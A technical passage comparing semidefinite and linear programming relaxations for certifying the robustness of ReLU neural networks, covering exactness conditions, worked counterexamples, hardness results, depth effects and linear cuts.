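Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, study DeepSDP, a related method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. DeepSDP computes a region that is certain to contain all of a network's outputs. If the region has flat sides, placing each side means maximising a linear function of the outputs, just as in the margin problem. The underlying SDP has the constraints of the basic SDP and an extra inequality for each pair of neurons:

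(zⱼ − zᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ − (yⱼ − yᵢ)) ≤ 0.

ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input. The difference between two outputs is therefore zero or has the same sign as the difference between their pre-activations, and it is no larger in magnitude. Azuma and colleagues leave these pair inequalities out of their proofs. Because any real network satisfies them, an SDP that is exact without them stays exact when they are added.

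They state exactness results for three cases. For a single neuron, the SDP is exact under a condition on the centre of the input interval. Some such condition is necessary, since the SDP bound for the interval [−5, 1], whose centre is −2, was 1.125, while the exact value is 1. For a layer with a diagonal weight matrix and inputs in a box, each neuron has its own input, so the problem splits into single-neuron problems. The theorem for this case omits the condition on the centre, but its proof requires it for every neuron. The interval [−5, 1] is a counterexample to the theorem as stated, because a layer with one neuron has a diagonal weight matrix.

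A small example shows that Theorem 5.6, in the April 2025 version, is false. The theorem makes the much stronger claim that the SDP is exact for every single-layer network whose inputs lie in a ball. If this were true, the basic SDP would determine robustness exactly for networks with one hidden layer under Euclidean perturbations.

Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be unit vectors in the plane at 120° to each other. The hidden layer has two neurons for each vector, ReLU(aₖ·x) and ReLU(−aₖ·x), and the objective is to maximise the sum of all six outputs over the unit disc. Each pair adds up to |aₖ·x|, so the sum is |a₁·x| + |a₂·x| + |a₃·x|. Its true maximum is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, reached when x equals one of the three vectors.

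In the SDP, the ceilings for each pair add up to ‖yₖ‖, where yₖ is the pre-activation vector for aₖ. Let the two input vectors be perpendicular to e and to each other, each with squared length ½. Their squared lengths add up to 1, as the disc requires. Every yₖ then has length 1/√2, and the sum is 3/√2, or about 2.121. No other choice does better, because the squares of the three lengths always add up to at most 3/2. The three bounds are:

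| | Maximum of the sum |
|---|---|
| True network | 2 |
| SDP | 2.121 |
| Triangle LP | 3 |

The LP's value comes from x = 0, where each of the six upper lines allows an output of ½.

The pair inequalities don't remove this false solution. In it, each output vector is half its pre-activation vector plus a multiple of e that is the same for all of them, so two output vectors differ by half of d, the difference between their pre-activation vectors. The left-hand side of the inequality is then ½d·(½d − d) = −¼‖d‖², which is never positive. So the full SDP behind DeepSDP is loose here as well.

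The objective z₁ − 0.99z₂ with two identical neurons, from the discussion of Grothendieck's inequality, is also a counterexample to the theorem without the pair inequalities. It has a single input, so the ball is an interval, and the SDP's bound was at least 50 times the true maximum. In this case the pair inequality does help, because it forces identical neurons to have identical outputs.

The error in the proof appears to be in Lemma 5.5, which holds some quantities fixed although they depend on the solution. The argument of the previous subsection shows what a correct theorem would have to assume. For a ball of radius ρ, the same steps lead to the condition that

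‖g‖/ρ is at least the largest eigenvalue of Σⱼ (max(cⱼ, 0)/(2sⱼ)) wⱼwⱼᵀ.

With the three vectors, ‖g‖/ρ is 2 at the worst input, but the largest eigenvalue is 3, so the condition fails. If each neuron has its own input and the ball is centred at zero, as in the example where the SDP gave 28 for 784 neurons, ‖g‖/ρ is twice the largest eigenvalue and the condition holds. SDP-CROWN's exactness result for centred balls also concerns neurons with separate inputs, so the three-vector counterexample doesn't contradict it.

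### How much a ball can cost

The SDP's bound is not exact for every ball. But when the ball is centred at zero, the neurons have no constant terms and the output weights are nonnegative, as in this example, the bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the true maximum. The corresponding limit for a box was 1.78.

The proof reuses the random plane from Grothendieck's inequality. As before, write the true maximum as half the maximum of Σsₖ(aₖ·x) over signs sₖ and inputs x. Each aₖ is now a neuron's weight vector multiplied by its output weight, and one extra vector is the sum of all the others. For fixed signs, the best x in a ball of radius ρ points along Σsₖaₖ, so the true maximum is ½ρ times the greatest possible length of Σsₖaₖ. The square of this length is

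Σ (aⱼ·aₖ)sⱼsₖ,

where the sum runs over all pairs j and k. The SDP maximises the same expression with unit vectors in place of the signs, and its bound is ½ρ times the square root of the result.

The plane turns the best unit vectors into signs, and the average product of two signs is again 2/π times the vectors' inner product, plus higher powers of it with positive coefficients. Unlike in the earlier proof, the terms from these higher powers can't be negative, because the numbers aⱼ·aₖ are themselves inner products, which makes each term a squared length. The average squared value from the signs is therefore at least 2/π of the SDP's squared value, and taking square roots gives the factor √(π/2).

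In the three-vector example, the ratio is only 1.06. The guarantee has the same limits as the one for boxes, so it covers few real margin problems.

### Why exactness needs conditions

The bound cannot be exact for every network with one hidden layer unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any allowed input produces an output in a given range, even with one hidden layer, one output, and no restrictions except separate limits on each input and on the output. The problem stays hard when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. They also repair gaps in the original NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues, which did not show that an input that produces such an output can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification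 of Deep Networks* (2018) reaches the same conclusion about hardness for box inputs and one layer of sigmoid neurons, so the difficulty is not specific to ReLU.

An SDP solver reaches any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. If the SDP were exact for every network with one hidden layer on a box, it would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. So, unless P = NP, it must be loose for some of these networks, as must any other relaxation solvable in polynomial time.

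Sälzer and Lange's result covers only inputs limited by linear inequalities, so it doesn't apply to balls, but the result of Froese and colleagues does. A direct construction using the maximum cut problem shows where the difficulty comes from. In this NP-hard problem, one divides the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups.

Give the network one input for each edge of the graph. For each vertex, form a pre-activation y by adding up the inputs of its edges, where every edge counts as +1 at one end and −1 at the other. Include the neurons ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), so that each vertex contributes |y| to the sum of the outputs. As before, |y| is the maximum of sy over a sign s, and the signs divide the vertices into two groups. The input of an edge between vertices i and j then has a total weight of sᵢ − sⱼ, up to sign. This is ±2 if the edge joins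 different groups and 0 otherwise. Over the unit ball, the best input gives the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is

2√(number of edges that join different groups).

The largest sum of outputs therefore gives the maximum cut. This network has a centred ball, no constant terms and output weights of 1, so the problem is NP-hard even where the SDP is guaranteed to be within 25%. If Theorem 5.6 were correct, the SDP would find maximum cuts in polynomial time.

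The three-vector example is the simplest case of this construction. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can connect vertices in different groups, so the true maximum is 2√2. Each vertex has a weight vector of length √2, and the three vectors lie in a plane, 120° apart. Dividing the vectors by √2 gives the earlier example, with its maximum of 2.

NP-hardness does not explain every case in which the SDP is loose. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, since a verifier can then try every combination of on and off states and solve a linear program for each. The three-vector example has six neurons, and the neuron on [−5, 1] needs at most two linear programs. On such small problems the SDP is loose only because its constraints are too weak, and adding constraints can make it exact without contradicting the hardness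 results.

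## Why exactness is lost in deeper networks

As with one hidden layer, every error in the SDP for a deeper network starts with an input vector that points away from e. Zhang proves that if all the input vectors lie along e, so do the output vectors of every layer. Depth changes how often a solution with input vectors that point away from e achieves a better objective value than the true optimum, because the second layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs, and these may already point away from e.

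### Turning in small steps

The ReLU equation z·(z − y) = 0 makes z the perpendicular projection of y onto some direction. If the angle between z and y is α, the length of z is therefore ‖y‖ cos α. The output e·z is this length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between z and e.

For an input in [−1, 1], the SDP allows a vector x with value 0 and length 1, which is perpendicular to e. The true output for this input is 0. With one ReLU, the SDP's output is largest when z lies halfway between x and e, 45° from each. Going from x to z and projecting z onto e each multiply the length by cos 45°, so the output is cos²45° = 0.5. A second ReLU changes nothing in the real network, because its input is never negative. In the SDP, however, it allows three steps of 30° instead of two of 45°, which loses less length and raises the output to cos³30° ≈ 0.65.

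| ReLUs in a row | True output | Largest SDP output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.89 |

The SDP's output approaches 1, the full length of x. These figures assume that the SDP has no bounds on the hidden activations.

Adding a second ReLU can make an exact SDP bound loose. For ReLU(x) with x in [−3, 1], the SDP's maximum is 1, which is correct. The true maximum of ReLU(ReLU(x)) is also 1, but the SDP allows a larger value. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the first output vector z and e, the unit vector that represents the constant 1. The vector x lies in a ball with centre −e and radius 2, so z has length at most 2 − c. The second output is then at most (2 − c)(1 + c)/2, which reaches 1.125 at c = ½. In general, with k ReLUs in a row and an input in [l, u], where l < 0 < u, the SDP is exact only if |l| ≤ (1 + 2/k)u. This limit on |l|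 is 3u for one ReLU, 2u for two, and close to u for a long chain.

### From a ball to a hyperboloid

Zhang uses the repeated ReLU to explain why exactness is lost in the target problem, which is to find the smallest change to x̂ that brings the output within ρ of a target ẑ. With x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, as before, the second ReLU does not change the true distance, which is 2 − ρ for any ρ below 1.

Fix the first output vector z, at an angle θ to e. The ReLU equation places x on the plane through the tip of z that is perpendicular to z. The distance from x̂e to this plane is

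‖z‖ − x̂ cos θ = ‖z‖ + cos θ.

The SDP minimises this sum over all vectors z that the target allows. Turning z away from e reduces the cosine but usually requires a longer z.

With one ReLU, z must lie in the ball ‖z − e‖ ≤ ρ, which is convex. With two, the ball limits the second output vector instead. The condition left for z is the one that applied to x in the single-neuron problem,

‖z − 2e‖ − ‖z‖ ≤ 2ρ,

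whose boundary is a hyperboloid. The true solution z = (1 − ρ)e is on the boundary of both sets, but the hyperboloid curves away from the origin much more slowly. At ρ = 0.4, turning z by 10° reduces cos θ by 0.015. On the ball, z must become longer by 0.024, so turning doesn't pay. On the hyperboloid it needs only 0.007 more length, so turning lowers the sum.

Zhang leaves the rest of the calculation out, but it is short. Squaring the hyperboloid's equation gives ‖z‖ = (1 − ρ²)/(ρ + cos θ), so the SDP minimises

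(1 − ρ²)/(ρ + cos θ) + cos θ.

For ρ up to 0.707, the minimum is 2√(1 − ρ²) − ρ, reached when ρ + cos θ = √(1 − ρ²). For larger ρ, this angle would make e·z negative, violating an SDP constraint, so the minimum is (1 − ρ²)/ρ instead.

| ρ | True distance | SDP, one ReLU | SDP, two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.890 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.760 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.433 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.386 | 1.000 |
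| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.039 | 0.450 |

At ρ = 0.4, the SDP's solution has an input of −0.26, a first ReLU output of 0.47 and a second ReLU output of 0.64. In a real network, both outputs would be 0 at that input, because the second ReLU leaves the first's output unchanged.

With one ReLU the SDP was exact for every ρ below 0.5, but with two it is loose for every ρ between 0 and 1. Other starting points are less extreme. For a negative x̂ and a target ẑ above ρ, the SDP finds the true distance only if

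- |x̂| ≤ ẑ(ẑ − ρ)/ρ, with one ReLU,
- |x̂| ≤ ẑ(ẑ − ρ)/(ẑ + ρ), with two.

As ρ shrinks, the first limit grows without bound, so the one-layer SDP is always exact when the target is close enough. The second limit never exceeds ẑ. Adding layers therefore reduces the range of cases in which the relaxation is exact, and sometimes no such cases remain.

The second ReLU's input has a lower bound of 0, so its triangle shrinks to the line where output equals input. The triangle LP therefore gives the same result for both networks.

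Under Zhang's Corollary 2.3, the SDP relaxation stays exact at every depth when the target is already within ρ of the network's output at x̂. The SDP's minimum is then 0, which requires every input vector to equal its true value along e, so the vectors in all later layers also take their true values. The corollary is of little use to a verifier because reaching such a target requires no change to the input. Of the other exactness conditions in the previous section, only Dvijotham and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers more than one hidden layer.

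### Averages stop being harmless

A second source of error affects linear relaxations as much as the SDP. Both allow a layer's values to be an average of the values the network produces on different inputs. This averaging does not loosen the bound when there is only one hidden layer, but with two, the second layer's values can be computed from the first layer's average as if it came from a single real input.

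Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network, which has four ReLUs, computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) for (u₁, u₂). No input produces their average, (1, 1). The true minimum of the output is 1, but at (1, 1) the output would be 0. A relaxation that builds its linear constraints one layer at a time cannot exclude this point, however many neurons it considers together. This is the idea behind their theorem that the error can be arbitrarily large.

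Their theorem concerns linear constraints, but the basic SDP fails on this example too. The average of the two real matrices satisfies all the first layer's constraints, including any valid bounds on u₁ and u₂. In this average, u₁ has value 1 and square 2, so the matrix still contains the information that u₁ is really 0 or 2, but the second layer's constraints don't use it. All four pre-activations have value 0, so setting all four output vectors to zero satisfies every constraint. The SDP's lower bound is therefore 0, the same as the triangle LP's.

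### Zhang's layer-by-layer experiment

Zhang tested how quickly exactness disappears in trained networks by truncating two MNIST classifiers after their first, second or third layer and solving the target problem for each truncated network. One classifier had three fully connected layers of 50 neurons and took images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The other took full-size images and had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons.

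Each setting had 1,000 instances. The starting point x̂ was one image, and the target ẑ was the output of the same layers for the previous image, so some input always reached the target. Zhang counted a solution as rank-one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

For the convolutional network, the success rate reached 100% with one layer but was 0% with two or more. The fully connected network's success rate also fell with depth, but less sharply. With one layer, the SDP was most likely to be loose at intermediate values of ρ, as in the single-neuron problem. At large ρ, it became exact again because x̂ already satisfied the constraint.

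The 0% is strong evidence of looseness but not proof. The SDP for the convolutional network was too large for a standard solver, so Zhang used a local search over matrices of rank at most two, which can miss a rank-one solution. The one-layer results suggest that the search rarely missed one that existed. A tie between worst inputs can also make an exact bound fail the rank test, as happened for |x| on [−1, 1] and happens for a network in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022). Such ties should be rare when the task is to find the nearest input to a particular image.

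More importantly, a rank test does not measure how loose a bound is. Bounds that are off by 0.1% and by 50% both fail it. Zhang's SDP also had no bounds on the hidden activations.

### Why bounds on hidden activations matter

Without such bounds, only the input constraints and the weights limit the lengths of the hidden vectors. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* derives a limit that grows from layer to layer. If the squared lengths in one layer add up to at most T, those in the next add up to at most (1 + T)F, where F is the sum of the squares of all the weights and constants between the two layers. For 20 neurons with 20 inputs each and weights of about 0.2, F is about 16. After five such layers, the limit is about a million times larger. The vectors may not reach this limit, but little in the SDP stops them from growing.

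A bound on an activation limits its vector directly. If the activation lies between 0 and u, the constraint is

‖z‖² ≤ u(e·z).

An activation's vector can be no longer than the activation's upper bound u, and it must have length 0 when the activation is 0. For ReLU(ReLU(x)) on [−3, 1], the first ReLU's output z lies between 0 and 1. Adding this bound limits ‖z‖ to 1, which lowers the SDP's maximum from 1.125 to the correct value of 1.

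How much a bound helps depends on how tight it is. In the target problem at ρ = 0.4, where the true distance is 1.6, different upper bounds on the first output give these results:

| Upper bound u | SDP, two ReLUs |
|---|---|
| None | 1.433 |
| 1 | 1.476 |
| 0.8 | 1.519 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 |

Even simple interval bounds can be enough. They were for Raghunathan and colleagues, whose SDP failed on more than 90% of images without them.

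*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the bounds do more harm than good. In its experiments on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, removing the bounds on the hidden layers barely changed the SDP's optimum and let the solver finish on deep networks where it otherwise failed. However, the comparison of optima covers only the problems that every method solved. The two earlier SDP methods solved at most 14% of the problems at ten layers and none at twelve, so the average comes almost entirely from shallower networks, where missing bounds matter least. The result is good evidence that small, shallow networks don't need the bounds, but it doesn't conflict with the failures that Raghunathan and colleagues saw on a wider network.

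### Inexact, but often still tighter than the LP

The LP is usually inexact in deep networks too, so an inexact SDP can still be the tighter of the two. Raghunathan and colleagues tested both relaxations on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.1, using a network trained against attacks, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. An attack succeeded on 9% of the images. The SDP failed to certify 18%, so at most 9% of the images were robust but uncertified. The LP, with the same interval bounds, certified none of the images.

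Chiu and Zhang's results for two hidden layers separate the effect of the bounds from that of the relaxation. The table shows how many of 1,000 images were verified for inputs in a ball of radius ρ.

| Training | ρ | LP | SDP without pre-activation bounds | SDP with them | Ceiling from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 | 728 | 866 | 911 | 916 |
| Normal | 0.5 | 232 | 534 | 696 | 732 |
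| Normal | 0.7 | 37 | 187 | 381 | 485 |
| Against attacks | 1.0 | 209 | 757 | 762 | 774 |
| Against attacks | 1.3 | 25 | 559 | 569 | 614 |
| Against the LP bound | 1.3 | 61 | 474 | 514 | 612 |

Even without the bounds, the SDP verified more images than the LP in every row. The bounds helped most on the normally trained network, where they doubled the number of verified images at the largest radius. On the network trained against attacks, they added at most ten images in these rows.

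## Cases where the semidefinite bound is no tighter, or looser

The SDP can be tighter than the triangle LP because it constrains neurons jointly. Its constraints on individual neurons are weaker than the LP's, so when the joint constraints add little, the LP can be equally tight or tighter. Stronger linear programs also capture some of the dependence between neurons without a semidefinite matrix variable.

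### One neuron alone

Take a neuron ReLU(x) with x between l and u, and let t = e·x be the value that the SDP assigns to its input. The input bound limits the squared length of the vector x to (l + u)t − lu. The SDP therefore allows outputs up to

½(t + √((l + u)t − lu)),

while the triangle's upper line is u(t − l)/(u − l). For an unstable neuron, both give the true output at t = l and t = u. Between these ends the SDP's curve is concave, so it cannot fall below the straight line that joins them, which is the triangle's upper line. The two coincide only when l = −u.

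At t = 0, the SDP allows half the geometric mean of |l| and u, and the LP allows half their harmonic mean. The two limits move apart as the interval becomes less balanced:

| l | u | LP's limit at t = 0 | SDP's limit at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.866 |
| −1 | 10 | 0.909 | 1.581 |
| −1 | 100 | 0.990 | 5 |

The same formula applies to a first-layer neuron with many inputs in a box. Each input vector can move up to a distance εᵢ from its centre, so the pre-activation vector can move up to the sum of |wᵢ|εᵢ, which is half the width of the neuron's interval [l, u].

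The SDP's higher limit on z in the middle of the interval does not always loosen the final bound. If the objective is z alone and x lies in [−1, 3], both relaxations give the correct maximum of 3. The bounds differ when other terms in the objective move the SDP's optimum away from the ends of the interval. For the objective z − 0.75x, the true maximum is 0.75, reached at both ends, and the LP gives the same value. The SDP gives 0.875, at x = 0.5.

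Raghunathan and colleagues note that the LP is tighter for a single ReLU in isolation. They also say that the SDP is tighter for several ReLUs, which is true of their examples but not in general. There is a counterexample with only two neurons.

### Stable neurons

Let two identical neurons compute z₁ = z₂ = ReLU(x) for x in [1, 3], and maximise z₁ − z₂. Both neurons are always on, so the true maximum is 0. The LP also gives 0, because each triangle shrinks to the line z = x.

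The basic SDP has no constraint that makes a stable neuron linear. It allows z₂ to be as low as t and z₁ to be as high as ½(t + s), where s = √(4t − 3) is the greatest length of the vector x. Since t = (s² + 3)/4, the difference is

½(s − t) = (1 − (s − 2)²)/8.

This is largest at s = 2 and t = 1.75, where it equals 0.125.

If a stable neuron's pre-activation ranges over an interval with centre c and half-width r, the SDP can overstate its output by up to r²/(4|c|), so halving the perturbation cuts this error to a quarter. The formula also holds for neurons that are always off. For example, a neuron with pre-activation in [−3, −1] always outputs 0, but the SDP allows outputs up to 0.125.

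This error matters most when the objective hardly depends on the input. If we change the example's objective to z₁ − a·z₂, the SDP is exact for every a between 0 and 5/6, because moving x to 3 then gains more than turning x's vector away from e. A margin is the difference between two scores, so a pixel's effects on them can nearly cancel.

A small network from Mao and colleagues computes max(x₁, x₂) for inputs in [0, 1] as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), where the second neuron is always on. The true maximum is 1. The triangle LP gives an upper bound of 1.5, and the basic SDP gives 1.261. Replacing ReLU(x₂) with x₂ before solving the SDP lowers its bound to 1.207. The stable neuron therefore loosens the basic SDP bound by about 0.05, but that bound is still tighter than the LP's because the other neuron is unstable.

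With one hidden layer, there is a simple limit on what the SDP can gain. The LP's error is at most the sum of

cⱼ|lⱼ|uⱼ/(|lⱼ| + uⱼ)

over the unstable neurons with positive output weights cⱼ, because each term is the greatest height of a triangle above the true output. The SDP's bound is never below the true maximum, so it cannot improve on the LP by more than this sum. If three neurons with output weight 1 are unstable, each with a range of [−0.1, 0.1], the most the SDP can gain is 0.15, however many neurons the network has. Meanwhile, every stable neuron with a positive weight is a possible source of error.

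For a network with few unstable neurons, the SDP bound is therefore at most slightly tighter than the LP bound, and it can be looser. Training against the LP bound tends to produce such networks. The redundant second ReLU in the previous section is also a stable neuron, which is why it loosened the SDP bound but not the LP bound. Adding the triangle's upper line to the SDP as a linear cut fixes both this problem and the single-neuron one.

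### Linear programs that use a neuron's separate inputs

In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the smallest convex set that contains every combination of a neuron's individual inputs and the resulting output, when the inputs range over a box. Their joint-input LP uses this set in place of the triangle.

For the neuron z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−ε, ε], the new upper limits are

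z₁ ≤ x₁ + ε and z₁ ≤ x₂ + ε.

When x₁ and x₂ lie between −ε and ε, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most x₁ + ε and at most x₂ + ε, because neither 0 nor x₁ + x₂ exceeds either limit. The average of these two limits is the triangle relaxation's upper line, so together they are at least as tight as that line. For z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), one of the limits is z₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding this to z₁ ≤ x₂ + ε gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2ε, which is the true maximum, while the SDP's bound is 2.414ε.

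With more inputs, each inequality gives some inputs their full weight, one input a reduced weight and the rest no weight. Ten inputs can require 1,260 inequalities, and this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The verifier therefore starts from the triangle LP, finds the most violated inequality for each neuron, adds it and solves again. Finding that inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

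For a single neuron, the joint-input LP can be much tighter than the triangle relaxation. Suppose a neuron sums n inputs in [−1, 1], half of them at 1 and half at −1. The pre-activation is 0, so the triangle allows an output of n/2. The joint-input LP allows only the true output, 0, because this input is a corner of the box. No convex relaxation of a single neuron with inputs in a box can be tighter than this LP, so the SDP can be tighter only by coupling different neurons.

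### Linear programs that group neurons

The verifier kPoly, which uses the k-ReLU relaxation described earlier, computes an exact convex hull for each group of neurons. This takes several minutes for a single group of four. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replaced this with an approximation that takes under 50 milliseconds. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide a layer's unstable neurons into many small, overlapping groups, normally of three.
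2. For each group, bound the pre-activations and their sums and differences, which takes 26 inequalities for three neurons.
3. Cut the resulting region into eight parts, one for each combination of on and off states. In each part the outputs are linear.
4. Enclose the eight parts and their outputs in one convex set, and add its inequalities to the LP.

They found that many groups of three worked better than fewer, larger groups.

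Grouping gave the exact bound in the two-neuron example, but it does not tighten the bound for the network that computes max(x₁, x₂) on [0, 1]. As Mao and colleagues point out, that network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives 1.5. The joint-input LP gives the exact value of 1.

### Neither kind is always tighter than the SDP

The order of the bounds is reversed for the random network with d inputs in [−1, 1] and m neurons. Each neuron outputs d at the corner that matches the signs of its weights, and 0 at the opposite corner. Averaging these two input-output pairs gives an input of 0 and an output of d/2. Any valid convex constraint on a single neuron and its inputs must allow this average, because it allows both pairs. The joint-input LP therefore allows every neuron to output d/2 at x = 0, so its bound is at least md/2, as is the triangle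 LP's.

Grouping neurons tightens the LP's bound only by a constant factor. For any three neurons, set each coordinate of the input to the sign that at least two of their three weights on it share. Each neuron's weights match these signs on about three quarters of the coordinates, so each pre-activation is about d/2. At the opposite input, all three outputs are 0. Averaging the two inputs again gives x = 0, now with outputs of about d/4. This works for every group of three, so the LP's bound is at least about md/4, however many groups it includes. With k neurons per group, the same argument gives about 0.4md/√k. To match the SDP's rate of growth, k would have to grow in proportion to d, and each group has 2ᵏ combinations of states.

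The table collects the bounds for four networks. The random one has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons.

| Network | True maximum | Joint-input LP | Groups of up to three | Basic SDP | Triangle LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | 2ε | 2ε | 2ε | 2.414ε | 3ε |
| Bollig's network | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.80 | 2 |
| max(x₁, x₂) on [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.261 | 1.5 |
| Random | at least 25,000 | at least 500,000 | at least about 250,000 | at most 63,000 | at least 500,000 |

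The basic SDP is sometimes tighter and sometimes looser than each kind of LP. On small networks the LPs are often tighter, while on wide layers with mixed signs the SDP is much tighter. The only linear relaxation that is always at least as tight as the SDP on one hidden layer is the convex hull of the whole layer. It is exact there because a linear objective has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, but computing it takes exponential time.

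### Measurements of the stronger linear programs

Müller et al. and Tjandraatmadja et al. tested the same networks with inputs restricted to a box. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified. Adversarial attacks give the upper bound on this number.

| Network | Triangle LP | Joint-input LP | kPoly | PRIMA | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
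| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 743 | 771 | 736 | 775 | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained against attacks | 373 | 398 | 399 | 446 | 482 |

On the normally trained networks in the first two rows, the stronger LPs verified far more images than the triangle LP but remained well below the ceiling. None of these experiments includes an SDP. Müller and colleagues left out SDP-FO, a fast SDP solver, because it took many hours per image and was outperformed by β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier. That result doesn't show which relaxation is tighter, since β-CROWN does well partly because it also uses case splits.

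*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) also has no SDP results in its comparison, although it uses seven networks on which earlier researchers had evaluated SDP-FO. Its method derives constraints between neurons from the search. If the verifier has already proved robustness for the case in which two neurons are both on, a linear inequality can exclude that combination from the remaining cases. On the hardest CIFAR-10 network, the method verified 54.5% of images, compared with 38% for the toolbox that contains PRIMA and an upper bound of 65%.

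Anderson and colleagues judge the joint-input LP to be tighter than the triangle but less effective overall inside branch and bound. A likely reason is that it takes longer to solve, and case splits remove the triangle's errors anyway. This judgement compares only the two linear programs, so it doesn't show whether either is tighter than the SDP. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound with whole-layer hulls never needs more subproblems than with single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The two findings are compatible, because a verifier can solve fewer subproblems and still take longer.

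The amount of computation required also limits the group methods. *PRIMA* avoids considering all possible groups, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) goes further by computing joint bounds only for a small subset of neurons chosen by a heuristic.

These methods would not be exact on deep networks even with unlimited computation. Mao and colleagues extend their single-layer result to linear constraints that cover several layers at once. If each constraint can cover only a fixed fraction of the layers, below 100%, some network makes the error arbitrarily large. Their proof inserts layers that leave the values unchanged until no constraint spans both of the parts it would need to connect. The theorem does not cover the SDP, whose matrix relates all layers, but extra ReLUs of this kind also loosen the basic SDP.

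They also show that one can rewrite any network so that whole-layer hulls bound it exactly. The rewriting requires the exact bounds, so the result proves that suitable networks exist but does not help to verify a given one.

### When both relaxations are exact

With one hidden layer, both relaxations give the exact maximum of the network's output if no output weight is positive. The output is then highest when each ReLU's value is as low as the relaxation allows, and that lowest value is the ReLU's true value.

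The LP is also exact if a single allowed input puts every neuron with a positive output weight at its upper bound and every neuron with a negative output weight at its lower bound. This happens, for example, when all output weights are positive and all neurons' weights on any given input have the same sign. It also happens when the inputs lie in a box and no two neurons share an input. In these cases the SDP bound is either equal to the LP bound or looser. For neurons with separate inputs, the two are equal if every neuron with a positive output weight satisfies −l ≤ 3u, a condition that a neuron that is always off does not meet.

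Some networks have exact bounds for a different reason. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) reaches its maximum with one neuron at the top of its range and the other at the bottom, yet both relaxations give the true maximum on any interval around zero. Baader and colleagues show that the triangle relaxation can exactly bound every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable, given the right network to compute it.

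For networks with one hidden layer, both relaxations are usually exact when the perturbation is small. The LP is exact once the input box is small enough for every neuron to be stable. The condition of Dvijotham and colleagues guarantees that the SDP is also exact at some smaller size, provided the objective has a nonzero slope in every input. Similarly, once branch and bound has split every unstable neuron, the SDP can't tighten the bound in the final subproblems.

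A reader should expect little or no gain from the basic SDP over the triangle LP in these cases:

- Few neurons are unstable, or their triangles are small.
- One allowed input brings nearly all the positively weighted neurons close to their upper bounds.
- The inputs lie in a box and few neurons share them.
- The network is deep and the SDP has no bounds on the hidden activations.

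## Adding linear cuts to the semidefinite relaxation

A linear cut is an extra linear inequality that every true behaviour of the network satisfies. Adding one either tightens a relaxation or leaves its bound unchanged. Cuts for the triangle LP can relate only the activations, but cuts for the SDP can also use the entries of P that stand for products of activations. The most effective cuts use these entries.

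### The triangle's upper line

The simplest cut is the side of the triangle that the basic SDP lacks. Batten and colleagues add it for every neuron. If the pre-activation w·x + b lies between l and u, the cut is

P[z] ≤ k(w·P[x] + b − l) + max(0, l), where k = (max(0, u) − max(0, l))/(u − l).

For an unstable neuron, the cut is the usual upper line. For a neuron that is always on, k is 1 and the cut becomes z ≤ y, which together with z ≥ y makes the neuron linear. For a neuron that is always off, the cut becomes z ≤ 0.

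The new bound is at least as tight as both the basic SDP's and the triangle LP's (their Proposition 1). This holds because every solution of the new SDP also satisfies the basic SDP's constraints, and the values in its top row satisfy all of the LP's constraints. The comparison with the LP requires both relaxations to use the same pre-activation bounds, since an LP with better bounds could still be tighter.

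Adding the cut to the SDP can give a tighter bound than either the LP or the basic SDP. For the network that computes max(x₁, x₂) on [0, 1], the LP bound is 1.5 and the basic SDP bound is 1.261. The cut makes the stable neuron linear, which lowers the SDP bound to 1.207.

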